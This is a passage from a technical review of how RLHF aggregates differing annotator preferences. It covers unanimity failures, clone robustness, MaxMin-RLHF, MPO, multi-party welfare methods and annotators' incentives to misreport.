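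Without that assumption about annotators, the first step may leave no vector, and Nasipuri and colleagues note that the rule then returns nothing. The rule also requires the majority's preference on every pair, which would have to come from sampling or from a separate estimate of each annotator's $\theta$. It lacks separability, the property that if two groups of annotators each produce the same ranking, merging the groups produces it too. Ge and colleagues present the rule more as a way to think about RLHF methods than as a replacement for them, and none of its four guarantees concerns strategic reporting.

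### Would a bigger reward model help?

Linear rewards are a severe restriction, while an unrestricted reward model respects unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail for models between these extremes. It can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree $d$. Three annotators, two features and $d(d+1)+2$ responses are enough for a failure, which means 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on their parameters.

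The proofs use datasets tailored to the reward model. These datasets contain enough disputed responses to determine the best-fitting function completely, plus two nearly identical responses that this function ranks opposite to everyone's preference. The proofs don't show how often an ordinary dataset would contain such an arrangement. Larger models also require more disputed responses, and the reward models in use are far bigger than the networks in the proofs.

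Developers can also change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses point in every direction equally often and all have the same length. No direction then counts for more than its share. Majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons will never be this regular, but developers control which pairs they show and could reweight the comparisons they already have.

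Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters most where a few written principles replace a large group of annotators, who almost never agree completely. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on judgments guided by a list of principles, is one example. One response can easily be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, and a reward model that ranked it lower would be hard to defend.

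### Near-duplicate responses

The seven annotators' rankings also show another weakness, which is that adding similar responses can change the winner. If A and B were the only responses, A would win by five votes to two, but adding C and D, two inferior variants of B, makes B win. Every annotator ranks B, C and D next to each other. Voting theorists call such options clones, and Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding clones should not change which option wins.

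Language models often produce clones, since they can phrase one answer in many ways. Procaccia and colleagues showed that the number of phrasings can change the learned rewards even when annotators do not care which phrasing they get. In their example, 40% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z, 30% rank them Z, X, Y and 30% rank them Y, Z, X. The annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise, picking their first choice over their second 91% of the time. X beats Y in 64% of comparisons, Y beats Z in 64% and Z beats X in 55%.

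| | X | Y | Z | Copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count without the copy | **1.09** | 1.00 | 0.91 | – |
| Borda count with the copy | 1.54 | **1.64** | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The copy adds an easy comparison for Y and a difficult one for X, so the winner changes from X to Y although nobody's opinion has changed. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to handle, so Procaccia and colleagues ask for robustness to approximate clones. As a new response gets closer to an existing one, its effect on the other responses' rewards should approach zero, and the two similar responses' rewards should converge.

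They achieve this by giving each response a weight $w(y)$. Imagine a space $S$ that contains all possible responses, with similar ones close together. The weight of $y$ is the fraction of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

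Suppose $S$ is a unit square and the data contain responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The original and the copy divide the rest, with weights of 0.025 and 0.395. By the same argument as before, the fitted rewards now follow a weighted Borda count, in which beating five paraphrases of one answer is worth little more than beating one. In the seven-annotator example, if A represented half of the space and B, C and D a sixth each, A would win by 0.61 to 0.56 under honest reporting.

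All of this depends on the chosen distance, which in practice would come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The guarantee assumes that every annotator's reward changes gradually with this distance, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing its embedding. The boundaries of $S$ also matter, because a bizarre response far from all the others may be the nearest one to a large region that contains no sensible answers, which gives it a large weight. Halpern and colleagues say that the method replaces the task of detecting duplicates with that of specifying when responses count as close.

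Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, descriptions that stressed romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions that stressed art did. With the weighted loss, adding the near-copies left the average rewards about the same, and other choices of $S$ gave similar results. The researchers set up this case to show the problem, and they say it does not show how common clones are in real training data.

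## MaxMin-RLHF: protecting the worst-off group

In pooled RLHF, a group's influence depends on how many comparisons it supplies, so a small group with unusual preferences barely affects the policy. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) proposes fitting a separate reward model for each group, then training one policy to maximize the lowest of the groups' rewards. This applies the egalitarian rule to groups instead of individuals.

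### What a single reward costs a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues first prove a lower bound on how badly pooled RLHF serves a distinctive group. Each group $u$ has an ideal policy $\pi_u$, which RLHF would produce from that group's reward alone. The group's alignment gap is how much worse the pooled policy scores than $\pi_u$ on the group's own reward minus the KL penalty.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, which the base policy produces equally often. The majority, 80% of annotators, give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1, and the minority give the reverse. With $\eta = 1$, majority annotators choose A 88% of the time and minority annotators choose it 12% of the time, so A wins 73% of the pooled comparisons. At $\beta = 1$, the policy trained on the pooled reward also produces A 73% of the time. The alignment gap is 1.00 for the minority and 0.09 for the majority.

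In the notation used so far, the general bound is

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda\,\beta^2}{64\,L}\cdot\frac{\delta_u^2\,(1-w_u)^2}{D^2}.$$

- $\delta_u$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, it is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.76 in the example. With more groups, it is how much further group $u$ is from some reference group than any other group is, and the bound applies only if this is positive.
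- $w_u$ is the group's share of the feedback. Pooled choice probabilities are weighted averages, so they lie closer to the larger group. The 73% in the example is 61 percentage points from the minority's figure and 15 from the majority's.
- $D$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. With long feature vectors, a small difference in $\theta$ can account for a large difference in choices, so the bound is weaker.
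- $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the responses' features. It is zero if two different values of $\theta$ can produce the same rewards, because groups could then differ in $\theta$ and still want the same policy.
- $\beta$ appears because a weaker KL penalty lets the policy follow the pooled reward further.
- $L$ is one divided by the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response.

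The published formula has $\delta_u(1-w_u)$ without the squares, but the proof squares the distance between the groups' parameters, so the formula should include the squares. The proof also assumes that one reward model can reproduce the pooled choice probabilities exactly, which is often false when people disagree. $L$ makes the bound useless for predicting the size of a real gap. A language model can write so many responses that the rarest have tiny probabilities, which pushes the right-hand side almost to zero. The theorem is more useful for identifying what makes a gap likely to grow.

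Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. But the gap compares a shared policy with one tailored to a single group, so when groups disagree, every shared policy leaves a gap for at least one of them. In the example, the max-min policy produces A and B equally often, which leaves both groups with a gap of 0.43. The minority gains a lot, but the average gap per person rises from 0.27 to 0.43.

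### Sorting annotators into groups

If developers know who belongs to which group, they can simply fit one reward model to each group's comparisons. Otherwise, Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit statistical models with hidden categories. It starts from a fixed number of reward models and repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

1. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that annotator's choices. Assign the annotator to the reward model with the highest product.
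2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the annotators now assigned to it.

For example, one reward model might give an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, for a product of 0.22. Another might give them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27. The annotator joins the second group, although the evidence is nearly even. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) instead divides each annotator's comparisons between the groups. If the two groups were equally large, it would count this annotator's comparisons 44% towards the first group and 56% towards the second.

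Both versions require developers to record which comparisons came from the same annotator and to choose the number of groups.

### Raising the lowest reward

With a reward $r_u$ for each group, the training objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta^{-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, then makes one reinforcement learning update to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average. As one group catches up, another may become the lowest, so training can switch back and forth between them.

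This requires comparing reward levels across groups, which cannot be determined from the data. In the A and B example, adding 5 points to the minority's fitted reward for both responses would fit the data equally well. The minority's rewards would then be 4 and 6, the majority would always look worse off, and the max-min policy would be the majority's ideal one, with A at 88%. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) warns that if one reward is always the lowest, it largely determines the policy.

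They correct this by subtracting $\beta^{-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[\exp(\beta\, r_u(x,y))]$ from each reward, which cancels any constant added to the reward. Each group's value in the max-min objective is then the negative of its alignment gap, so the method minimises the largest gap.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a similar objective, which minimises the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses compared with its own ideal policy. Suppose one group could get at most 10 and another at most 3. Given a choice between a policy that gives them 5 and 3 and one that gives them 8 and 2, the max-min rule selects the first because its minimum is higher. Minimising the largest regret selects the second, because its largest regret is 2 instead of 5. This avoids imposing a large loss on one group to help another that no policy could make much better off,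 but it can also leave a group with low utility because that group never had much to gain.

### Tests with film reviews and simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by having GPT-2, a small language model, continue film reviews from IMDb. In 80% of the preference data, a sentiment classifier picked the more positive review. In the other 20%, the shorter review won. Pooled RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

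These two preferences hardly conflict, since a short, enthusiastic review satisfies both groups. The test therefore shows that pooled training can miss an easy compromise, but it gives little evidence about what happens when one group's gain is another's loss. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with LLaMA 3.2-3B, a newer open model, and their single-reward policy neglected sentiment instead of brevity, so the set-up evidently affects which preference is neglected.

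The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of opposed groups. In the first pair, group A wanted answers an elementary school student could understand, and group B wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. In the second, one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted very informative ones. The third pair disagreed over whether answers should be friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 simulated 40 annotators for each group, 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, expectation-maximisation had sorted all of them into the correct groups.

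The researchers then trained single reward models on different mixtures of the groups. GPT-4 also judged how often each final policy beat the original Tulu2-7B by a group's standard, using 50 prompts. These are the results for the first pair:

| Training | Reward accuracy, A | Reward accuracy, B | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
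| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even at a 2:1 ratio of majority to minority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. MaxMin-RLHF beat the 10:1 policies on the minority's win rate by 15, 10 and 11 percentage points in the three pairs. However, the researchers describe the annotators behind the MaxMin reward models as evenly split, so the 1:1 policies are the fairer comparison. Compared with those, MaxMin-RLHF raised the lower of the two groups' win rates by only 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the improvements is convincing by itself.

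Simulated annotators with a one-sentence preference are also much easier to sort into groups than real people. In the study by Ali and colleagues, members of the same demographic group agreed only weakly with one another. The method also protected the group that wanted unfriendly answers as much as any other, which raises the question of limits on harm, discussed in the section on random dictatorship.

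### Cost and stability

MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning updates. Wang and colleagues say this process takes a lot of compute and is unstable when objectives compete. They tried only two strengths of the KL penalty in their comparison because reinforcement learning was so compute-intensive.

MPO, short for Mixing Preference Optimization, starts instead from a separate policy for each objective, which developers can train by ordinary methods. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy for their corrected max-min objective is a weighted geometric mean of these policies:

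$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_u \pi_u(y\mid x)^{\alpha_u}, \qquad \alpha_u \ge 0,\quad \sum_u \alpha_u = 1.$$

Only the weights $\alpha_u$ remain to be learned, and this requires no reinforcement learning. In the A and B example, equal weights on the groups' ideal policies again give the 50–50 policy. However, MPO needs all the separate policies in memory.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the three objectives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each policy against the original model. Under the weaker KL penalty, the lowest of the three win rates was 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF, 46.3% for MPO and 44.8% for a model made by averaging the parameters of the three single-objective models. Under the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1%, 53.1% and 50.0%. MaxMin-RLHF came last under both penalties, although it was designed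 to raise the lowest win rate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the MaxMin policy learned from ready-made public reward models while the MPO policies learned directly from preference data. The three objectives were also qualities of an answer rather than groups of people.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also avoids separate reward models. Its method assumes developers know each annotator's group. It fits a single policy directly to the comparisons and gives more weight to groups with higher accumulated loss. But a group can have a high loss even if the policy doesn't neglect it. If a group's members split evenly on every pair, no policy can bring their average loss below 0.69, whereas the loss for a group that agrees 95% of the time can fall to 0.20. The method can then keep giving more weight to the evenly split group,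 even though no policy could satisfy it.

### How many comparisons each annotator must give

One comparison per annotator is not enough for an egalitarian method. Suppose two populations have linear rewards. Half the annotators in the first have $\theta = (1,0)$ and half have $\theta = (-1,0)$, while in the second half have $(0,1)$ and half have $(0,-1)$. A response with features $(1,0)$ gives the two halves of the first population utilities of 1 and −1, but gives everyone in the second 0. A response with features $(0,1)$ does the reverse. An egalitarian should therefore choose $(0,1)$ for the first population and $(1,0)$ for the second. But every comparison splits both populations 50–50, because the two halves of each have opposite preferences, so one comparison per annotator can't distinguish the populations. Chidambaram and colleagues prove their negative result with such opposite pairs,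 and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example.

If everyone now compares $(1,1)$ with $(0,0)$, and then $(1,-1)$ with $(0,0)$, everyone who picks $(1,1)$ also picks $(1,-1)$ in the first population but rejects $(1,-1)$ in the second. Each question still splits both populations evenly, but we can tell the populations apart by looking at each person's two answers together.

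Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator are enough to determine the entire distribution of $\theta$, and therefore any welfare function of it. The result requires that rewards are linear, that every $\theta$ has length 1, that developers can find a pair of responses that differ in any given direction, and that the number of annotators is unlimited. For simplicity, the main proof assumes that annotators always choose the response with the higher reward, but Ge and colleagues extend the result to noisy choices.

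The reasoning starts from the average preference vector $\bar\theta$, which a single comparison per annotator does reveal. Let $q$ be the difference between two responses' features, scaled to length 1, and let $Q(q)$ be the share of annotators who choose the response that $q$ points towards. If one averages all the directions that a person accepts, the sideways parts cancel and the result points along that person's $\theta$. Averaging over people gives

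$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big],$$

where $q$ is uniformly random and $c_d$ is a constant that depends only on the number of features. With two comparisons, the same calculation on products of directions gives the average of $\theta\theta^\top$. This matrix and $\bar\theta$ together determine the variance of people's utilities from any response, so developers can penalise responses that divide people. A longer argument recovers the rest of the distribution.

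Ge and colleagues can recover $\bar\theta$ from a single comparison because they require every $\theta$ to have length 1. This requirement rules out the earlier counterexample, in which some annotators cared ten times as much as others. Their result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that comparisons do not reveal average utility, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves for anonymous data. The requirement fixes the scale for comparing people by assumption, and an egalitarian method built on their result uses the same scale.

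Developers can also ask each annotator a single, more informative question. Ge and colleagues show that asking whether the annotator strongly prefers one response is enough to identify the distribution of preferences, for almost any definition of "strongly", if developers can also control how far apart the responses are. Chidambaram and colleagues instead propose asking for the best of three responses. Suppose the three have features $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and annotators choose with Bradley-Terry noise extended to three options. The divided first population picks the middle response 24% of the time, while the second, which is indifferent among all three, picks it 33% of the time. A theorem from econometrics guarantees that such choices identify the distribution under mild conditions, if the responses are varied enough.

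Finite samples remain a problem for a strict max-min rule, because its result can depend on a tiny group. If one annotator in a thousand belongs to the worst-off group, a random sample of 500 annotators has a 61% chance of including no one from that group.

### Gaining by looking worse off

Even when there is enough feedback to recover everyone's reported preferences exactly, an annotator can gain by reporting false ones. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows this with two annotators and two responses. Annotator 1 has $\theta_1 = (1,0)$ and annotator 2 has $\theta_2 = (1/2, 1/2)$. Response $a$ has features $(1/2,1/2)$ and response $b$ has features $(3/4,0)$. Annotator 1 considers reporting $(1,-1)$ instead of $\theta_1$.

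| | Response $a$ | Response $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 1, utility implied by the false report | 0 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 2, true utility | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Without the KL penalty, the method picks $a$ when reports are honest, because the lowest utility is 1/2 under $a$ and 3/8 under $b$. After the false report, the lowest utility under $a$ appears to be 0, so the method picks $b$. Annotator 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and annotator 2's falls to 3/8.

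A policy can also randomise. If it produces $b$ with probability $p$, annotator 1 appears to get $3p/4$ and annotator 2 gets $1/2 - p/8$. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at $p = 4/7$. Annotator 1's true utility is then $1/2 + p/4 = 9/14$, a gain of 1/7. A more exaggerated report of $(1,-10)$ helps annotator 1 more by raising $p$ to 93%, unless the method limits how extreme reports can be.

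Annotator 1 is indifferent to the second feature but pretends to dislike it. This makes $a$ look very bad for annotator 1, and the max-min rule helps whoever looks worst off. The lie would be hard to spot because, with $\eta = 1$, it raises the probability that annotator 1 chooses $b$ over $a$ only from 56% to 68%. The lie increases total utility but lowers the true minimum, which the rule is supposed to protect.

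Minimising the largest regret creates a similar incentive to misreport. In this example, honest reports would lead to $b$ with probability 2/3, and reporting $(1,-1)$ would raise that to 6/7. Maximising total utility does not prevent manipulation either, as the next section explains. The section on the Pessimistic Median covers how much welfare any fully strategyproof method must give up.

Another weakness of the max-min rule is that it ignores group size. If a few coordinated annotators gave answers distinctive enough to get their own reward model, their reports could count as much as those of a group of thousands. In pooled RLHF, they would supply only a tiny share of the comparisons.

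## Multi-party RLHF: learning each party's reward and maximising a welfare function

Once developers have fitted a separate reward for each group, they can combine the rewards with any welfare function, including max-min. Pessimistic Social Welfare (2024, revised 2026) trains a single policy for everybody using utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian welfare. It also allows for errors in the estimated rewards, whereas MaxMin-RLHF treats the estimates as correct. Each comparison is labelled with the party it came from. A party can be one person or a group of several annotators, as long as its preferences persist from one prompt to the next.

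### A compromise that pooling cannot find

Suppose half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Response | First half | Second half | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | **1/4** | **1/2** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With $\eta = 1$, the first half picks A over B 62% of the time and the second half 38% of the time, so the pooled comparisons split evenly. The other two pairs also split evenly. A pooled reward model therefore gives all three responses the same reward, and training leaves the base policy unchanged. With a separate reward for each half, the Nash and egalitarian rules both choose B.

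The utilitarian sum is 1 for every response, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer B, even knowing exactly how much each half values each response. If both halves valued B at 0.4, a utilitarian would reject it, but it would still win under the other two rules.

Even the Nash and egalitarian rules prefer B only to always producing A or always producing C. A policy that produced A half the time and C half the time would also give each side an expected utility of 1/2. Pessimistic Social Welfare considers only deterministic policies, so the policy can't choose randomly between A and C on a single prompt. But it averages each party's reward over all prompts before computing welfare, so a policy could still give one side its favourite on half the prompts and the other side its favourite on the rest.

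### From tagged comparisons to a policy

Let there be $M$ parties with $n$ comparisons each, and let $d$ be the number of features. Party $m$ has the reward

$$r_m(x,y) = \langle \theta_m, \varphi(x,y)\rangle + C_0, \qquad \theta_m = U\alpha_m.$$

All parties share the matrix $U$, which reduces the $d$ features to a much smaller number $k$ of qualities, and every party's comparisons help to estimate it. The vector $\alpha_m$ holds the $k$ weights that party $m$ puts on those qualities. If $d$ is 4,096 and $k$ is 5, each party has only five numbers of its own. The constant $C_0$ is large enough to make every reward positive, which the Nash product requires.

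The method has four steps:

1. Fit $U$ and all the $\alpha_m$ together by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. This gives an estimate $\hat\theta_m$ for each party.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate, which contains the preference vectors still compatible with that party's comparisons.
3. For each candidate policy, compute every party's average reward under the least favourable vector in its set, and combine these values with the chosen welfare function.
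4. Return the policy with the highest result.

The third step is the pessimistic one. Write $\bar\varphi_\pi$ for the average features of a policy's responses and $\Sigma_m$ for the matrix that records how much the features differed in party $m$'s comparisons. Apart from a limit on the length of $\theta$, the party's pessimistic value is

$$C_0 + \langle\hat\theta_m, \bar\varphi_\pi\rangle - \Gamma\sqrt{\bar\varphi_\pi^\top \Sigma_m^{-1}\bar\varphi_\pi},$$

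where $\Gamma$ is the size of the confidence set. Suppose a party's comparisons varied a lot in brevity but hardly at all in warmth, with $\Sigma_m = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and $\Gamma = 0.1$. A policy with features $(1,0)$ loses 0.1, and one with features $(0,1)$ loses 1. If the warm policy has an estimated reward of 2 and the brief one 1.5, pessimism reverses their order, to 1 against 1.4 (leaving out $C_0$). The method distrusts the high estimate because the party has said so little about warmth.

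### What the guarantee requires

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's welfare falls short of the best deterministic policy's by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(k^2 + \frac{d\,k^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The bound is the same for all three welfare functions, so choosing one over another does not require more data. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $C^*\sqrt{k/n}$.

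The benefit of sharing $U$ is in the middle term. If each party's vector were fitted separately, the bracket would be roughly $d$. With 4,096 features, five qualities, 1,000 parties and $\delta = 0.05$, sharing $U$ reduces it from roughly 4,096 to about 890, which cuts the bound by more than half if the constants are similar. But the theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so each party would have to supply well over 4,096 comparisons. Each annotator in the study by Ali and colleagues gave only 25 ratings, so a party can hardly be one person.

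The guarantee also requires enough parties to care about each of the $k$ qualities. If 999 parties care only about brevity and one cares only about warmth, the data contain little information about the direction in feature space that corresponds to warmth, and the theorem no longer applies. This is a problem for a method meant to protect unusual preferences. Preferences must vary enough across the group, but some parties can still agree with each other.

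The comparisons must also meet two conditions. Their features must differ in every direction, or some preference vectors would be indistinguishable. They must also cover responses like those the best policy gives, and $C^*$ measures this coverage. If no party has compared such responses, $C^*$ is large and the guarantee is weak. When parties supply different amounts of data, $n$ is the smallest amount, so the guarantee depends on the party with the least data.

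The Nash version also has a bound on how much one party could gain without a loss to any other, but this bound grows with the number of parties. With 100 parties, doubling one party's value raises the geometric mean by only 0.7%, so a policy can be very close to the Nash optimum and still treat one party much worse than necessary.

The constant $C_0$ has a larger effect than its technical role suggests, because the Nash choice depends on where zero is set. For a large $C_0$, the geometric mean is approximately

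$$C_0 + \text{average reward} - \frac{\text{variance of rewards across parties}}{2C_0},$$

so the penalty for inequality shrinks as $C_0$ grows. Comparisons cannot reveal $C_0$, and the method needs it to exceed the largest reward that the linear part could produce in either direction. The developers acknowledge that different values can lead to different policies.

### Taking turns in a simulation

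The test used simulated data, with 24 parties in three equal clusters, three prompts and nine possible responses to each prompt. For every prompt, each cluster had a specialist response that it liked much more than the other clusters did. A fourth response was a compromise that gave every party a positive reward. Only three of the 24 features affected the rewards.

The published rewards are enough to work out what each welfare function would choose with perfect information. The figures below leave out $C_0$ and the small differences within clusters.

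| Policy | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian optimum | 3.33 | −0.42 | −0.58 | **0.78** |
| Nash optimum | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Egalitarian optimum | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Compromise on every prompt | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The utilitarian optimum gives cluster 1 its specialist response on every prompt. The Nash and egalitarian optima give each cluster its specialist response on one prompt, in different orders. None of these optima uses the compromise response. Pooled RLHF does, because the compromise beats the common reference response in 84% of comparisons, against 74% for the specialist responses. In this simulation, the multi-party method does better than pooling by favouring different clusters on different prompts.

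Taking turns can be unfair when parties ask about different things. The method assumes that all parties face the same mix of prompts, but a person who asks about only one topic gains nothing from being favoured on the others.

At every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party, the simulated method had a smaller Nash shortfall than both forms of pooling and than fitting each party separately. Sharing $U$ reduced the average error in the preference vectors from 0.62 to 0.40 at the smallest size and from 0.23 to 0.12 at the largest. The gap left by pooling is small but does not disappear with more data. With the simulation's $C_0$ of 8.5, the Nash optimum scores about 9.22 and the compromise policy about 9.17.

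The experiment gives little evidence about how the method would work on a language model. The developers could evaluate each of the 729 deterministic policies, and they chose the size of the confidence sets by checking how often the sets contained the true preferences, which are known only in a simulation. They suggest gradient methods for larger problems but have not trained a language model this way.

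### Exaggerating a dislike

When each party has a separate reward, its reported preferences affect the policy, which gives it a reason to exaggerate them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows this for the utilitarian version with two annotators, each a party. As in the MaxMin-RLHF example, response $a$ has features $(1/2,1/2)$ and response $b$ has features $(3/4,0)$. Annotator 1 again has $\theta_1 = (1,0)$, but annotator 2 now has $\theta_2 = (0,1)$. Suppose the method has unlimited data and recovers the reported preferences exactly.

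| | Response $a$ | Response $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Annotator 2, true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| True sum | **1** | 3/4 |
| Annotator 1, utility implied by reporting $(1,-1)$ | 0 | 3/4 |
| Sum after the false report | 1/2 | **3/4** |

If both annotators report honestly, the method picks $a$. If annotator 1 instead reports $(1,-1)$, the method picks $b$, because the pretended dislike of the second feature cancels out annotator 2's liking for it. Annotator 1's utility then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while annotator 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

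The same false report also makes the Nash version choose $b$. For any positive $C_0$, the product after the lie is $C_0(C_0 + 1/2)$ for $a$ and $C_0(C_0+3/4)$ for $b$. Scaling all reports to the same length would not fix the utilitarian version, since $b$ would still win the sum by 0.53 to 0.50.

### Exaggerating along a feature nobody cares about

The loss in that example is a quarter of total utility. In a second example from the same paper, one strategic annotator can destroy almost all of it. There are eleven annotators and three features, and each reported vector can have length at most 1. Annotator 1 has $\theta_1 = (0,1,0)$, and each of the other ten has $\theta = (0.1, 0, 0)$.

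| Response | Features | True sum | Sum if annotator 1 reports $(0,0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (0.990, 0, 0) | **0.990** | 0.990 |
| $b$ | (0, 0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | **0.995** |

No annotator values the third feature, but response $b$ has a lot of it, along with a little of the second feature, which annotator 1 does value. By claiming to want the third feature as much as the rules allow, annotator 1 gets $b$ chosen and gains 0.1. The other ten lose all their utility, and total utility falls by 90%. If $b$ had 0.01 of the second feature instead, with the other numbers adjusted slightly, total utility would fall by 99%. In general, it can fall from nearly the largest reward any one annotator could have to arbitrarily close to zero.

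The paper defines social welfare as average utility, but its proof of this result uses the sum, as do the figures above. As averages, they would be 0.09 and 0.009, the same proportional loss but a much smaller absolute one. The difference matters because the length limit also caps how far one person can shift the total, so the loss in average utility that a single annotator can cause shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

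The lie succeeds here because the ten others care so little. If each had a preference vector of length 1, a single report could not outweigh them. Pessimistic Social Welfare assumes that the parties' vectors have similar lengths, so the example with many weak annotators violates this assumption. The example with two annotators, whose vectors both have length 1, satisfies it and loses just as large a share of the total. In the eleven-person example with $C_0 = 2$, the Nash version still chooses $a$ despite the lie, because it gives more weight to ten small gains than to one large gain of about the same total.

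Neither lie changes which of the two responses annotator 1 appears to prefer. With $\eta = 1$, the second lie raises the chance of choosing $b$ over $a$ from 52% to 73%, and the first raises it by less. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats this kind of manipulation, which works through choice probabilities, as the kind that disappears from pooled RLHF when annotators always choose the response with the higher reward. With separate rewards, some opportunities to manipulate would remain even if choices were deterministic. An annotator could still pretend to dislike the second feature by rejecting responses that differ only in having more of it.

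The 2026 revision of Pessimistic Social Welfare limits its guarantees to non-strategic feedback from identified parties. This scope is reasonable for a statistical theorem, and it may suit paid annotators who will never use the model. It is harder to defend for organised stakeholder groups, who know that the policy depends on their answers and can agree on what to report. Strategyproof methods fully protect against lying, but they all have a poor worst case, which the section on the Pessimistic Median describes.

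### Who counts as a party, and for how much

The method gives every party equal weight. Its developers call this a normative choice and do not analyse other weights. In their second simulation, weighting parties by the number of comparisons they supplied would change which response the utilitarian sum favours. One party values the two responses at 1 and 0.1, and the other values them at 0.2 and 1. With equal weights, the first response wins by 1.2 to 1.1. The second party supplied twice as many comparisons, so weighting by comparisons would make the second response win by 2.1 to 1.4.

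Equal weights prevent a party from gaining influence by supplying more data, but not by splitting up. If the second party registered as two parties with the same preferences, it would win by the same 2.1 to 1.4. The split would also change the choice under Nash welfare, but not under egalitarian welfare, because a duplicate leaves the minimum unchanged. Someone therefore has to decide whether two groups are really distinct, and the groups have a stake in that decision.

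The reward model can also weight parties unequally without anyone noticing. The method fits every party with the same choice precision, so a party whose annotators hurry and make more mistakes appears to have weaker preferences. If the first party's true precision were half what the model assumes, its fitted rewards would be 0.5 and 0.05, and the second response would win by 1.05 to 0.7.

When a party is a group, it still pools the differing preferences of its members. Smaller parties reduce this problem, but each has fewer comparisons to learn from. People also belong to several groups, and a conservative woman could count towards two parties or neither. The developers leave uncertain membership, overlapping membership and changing preferences to future work.

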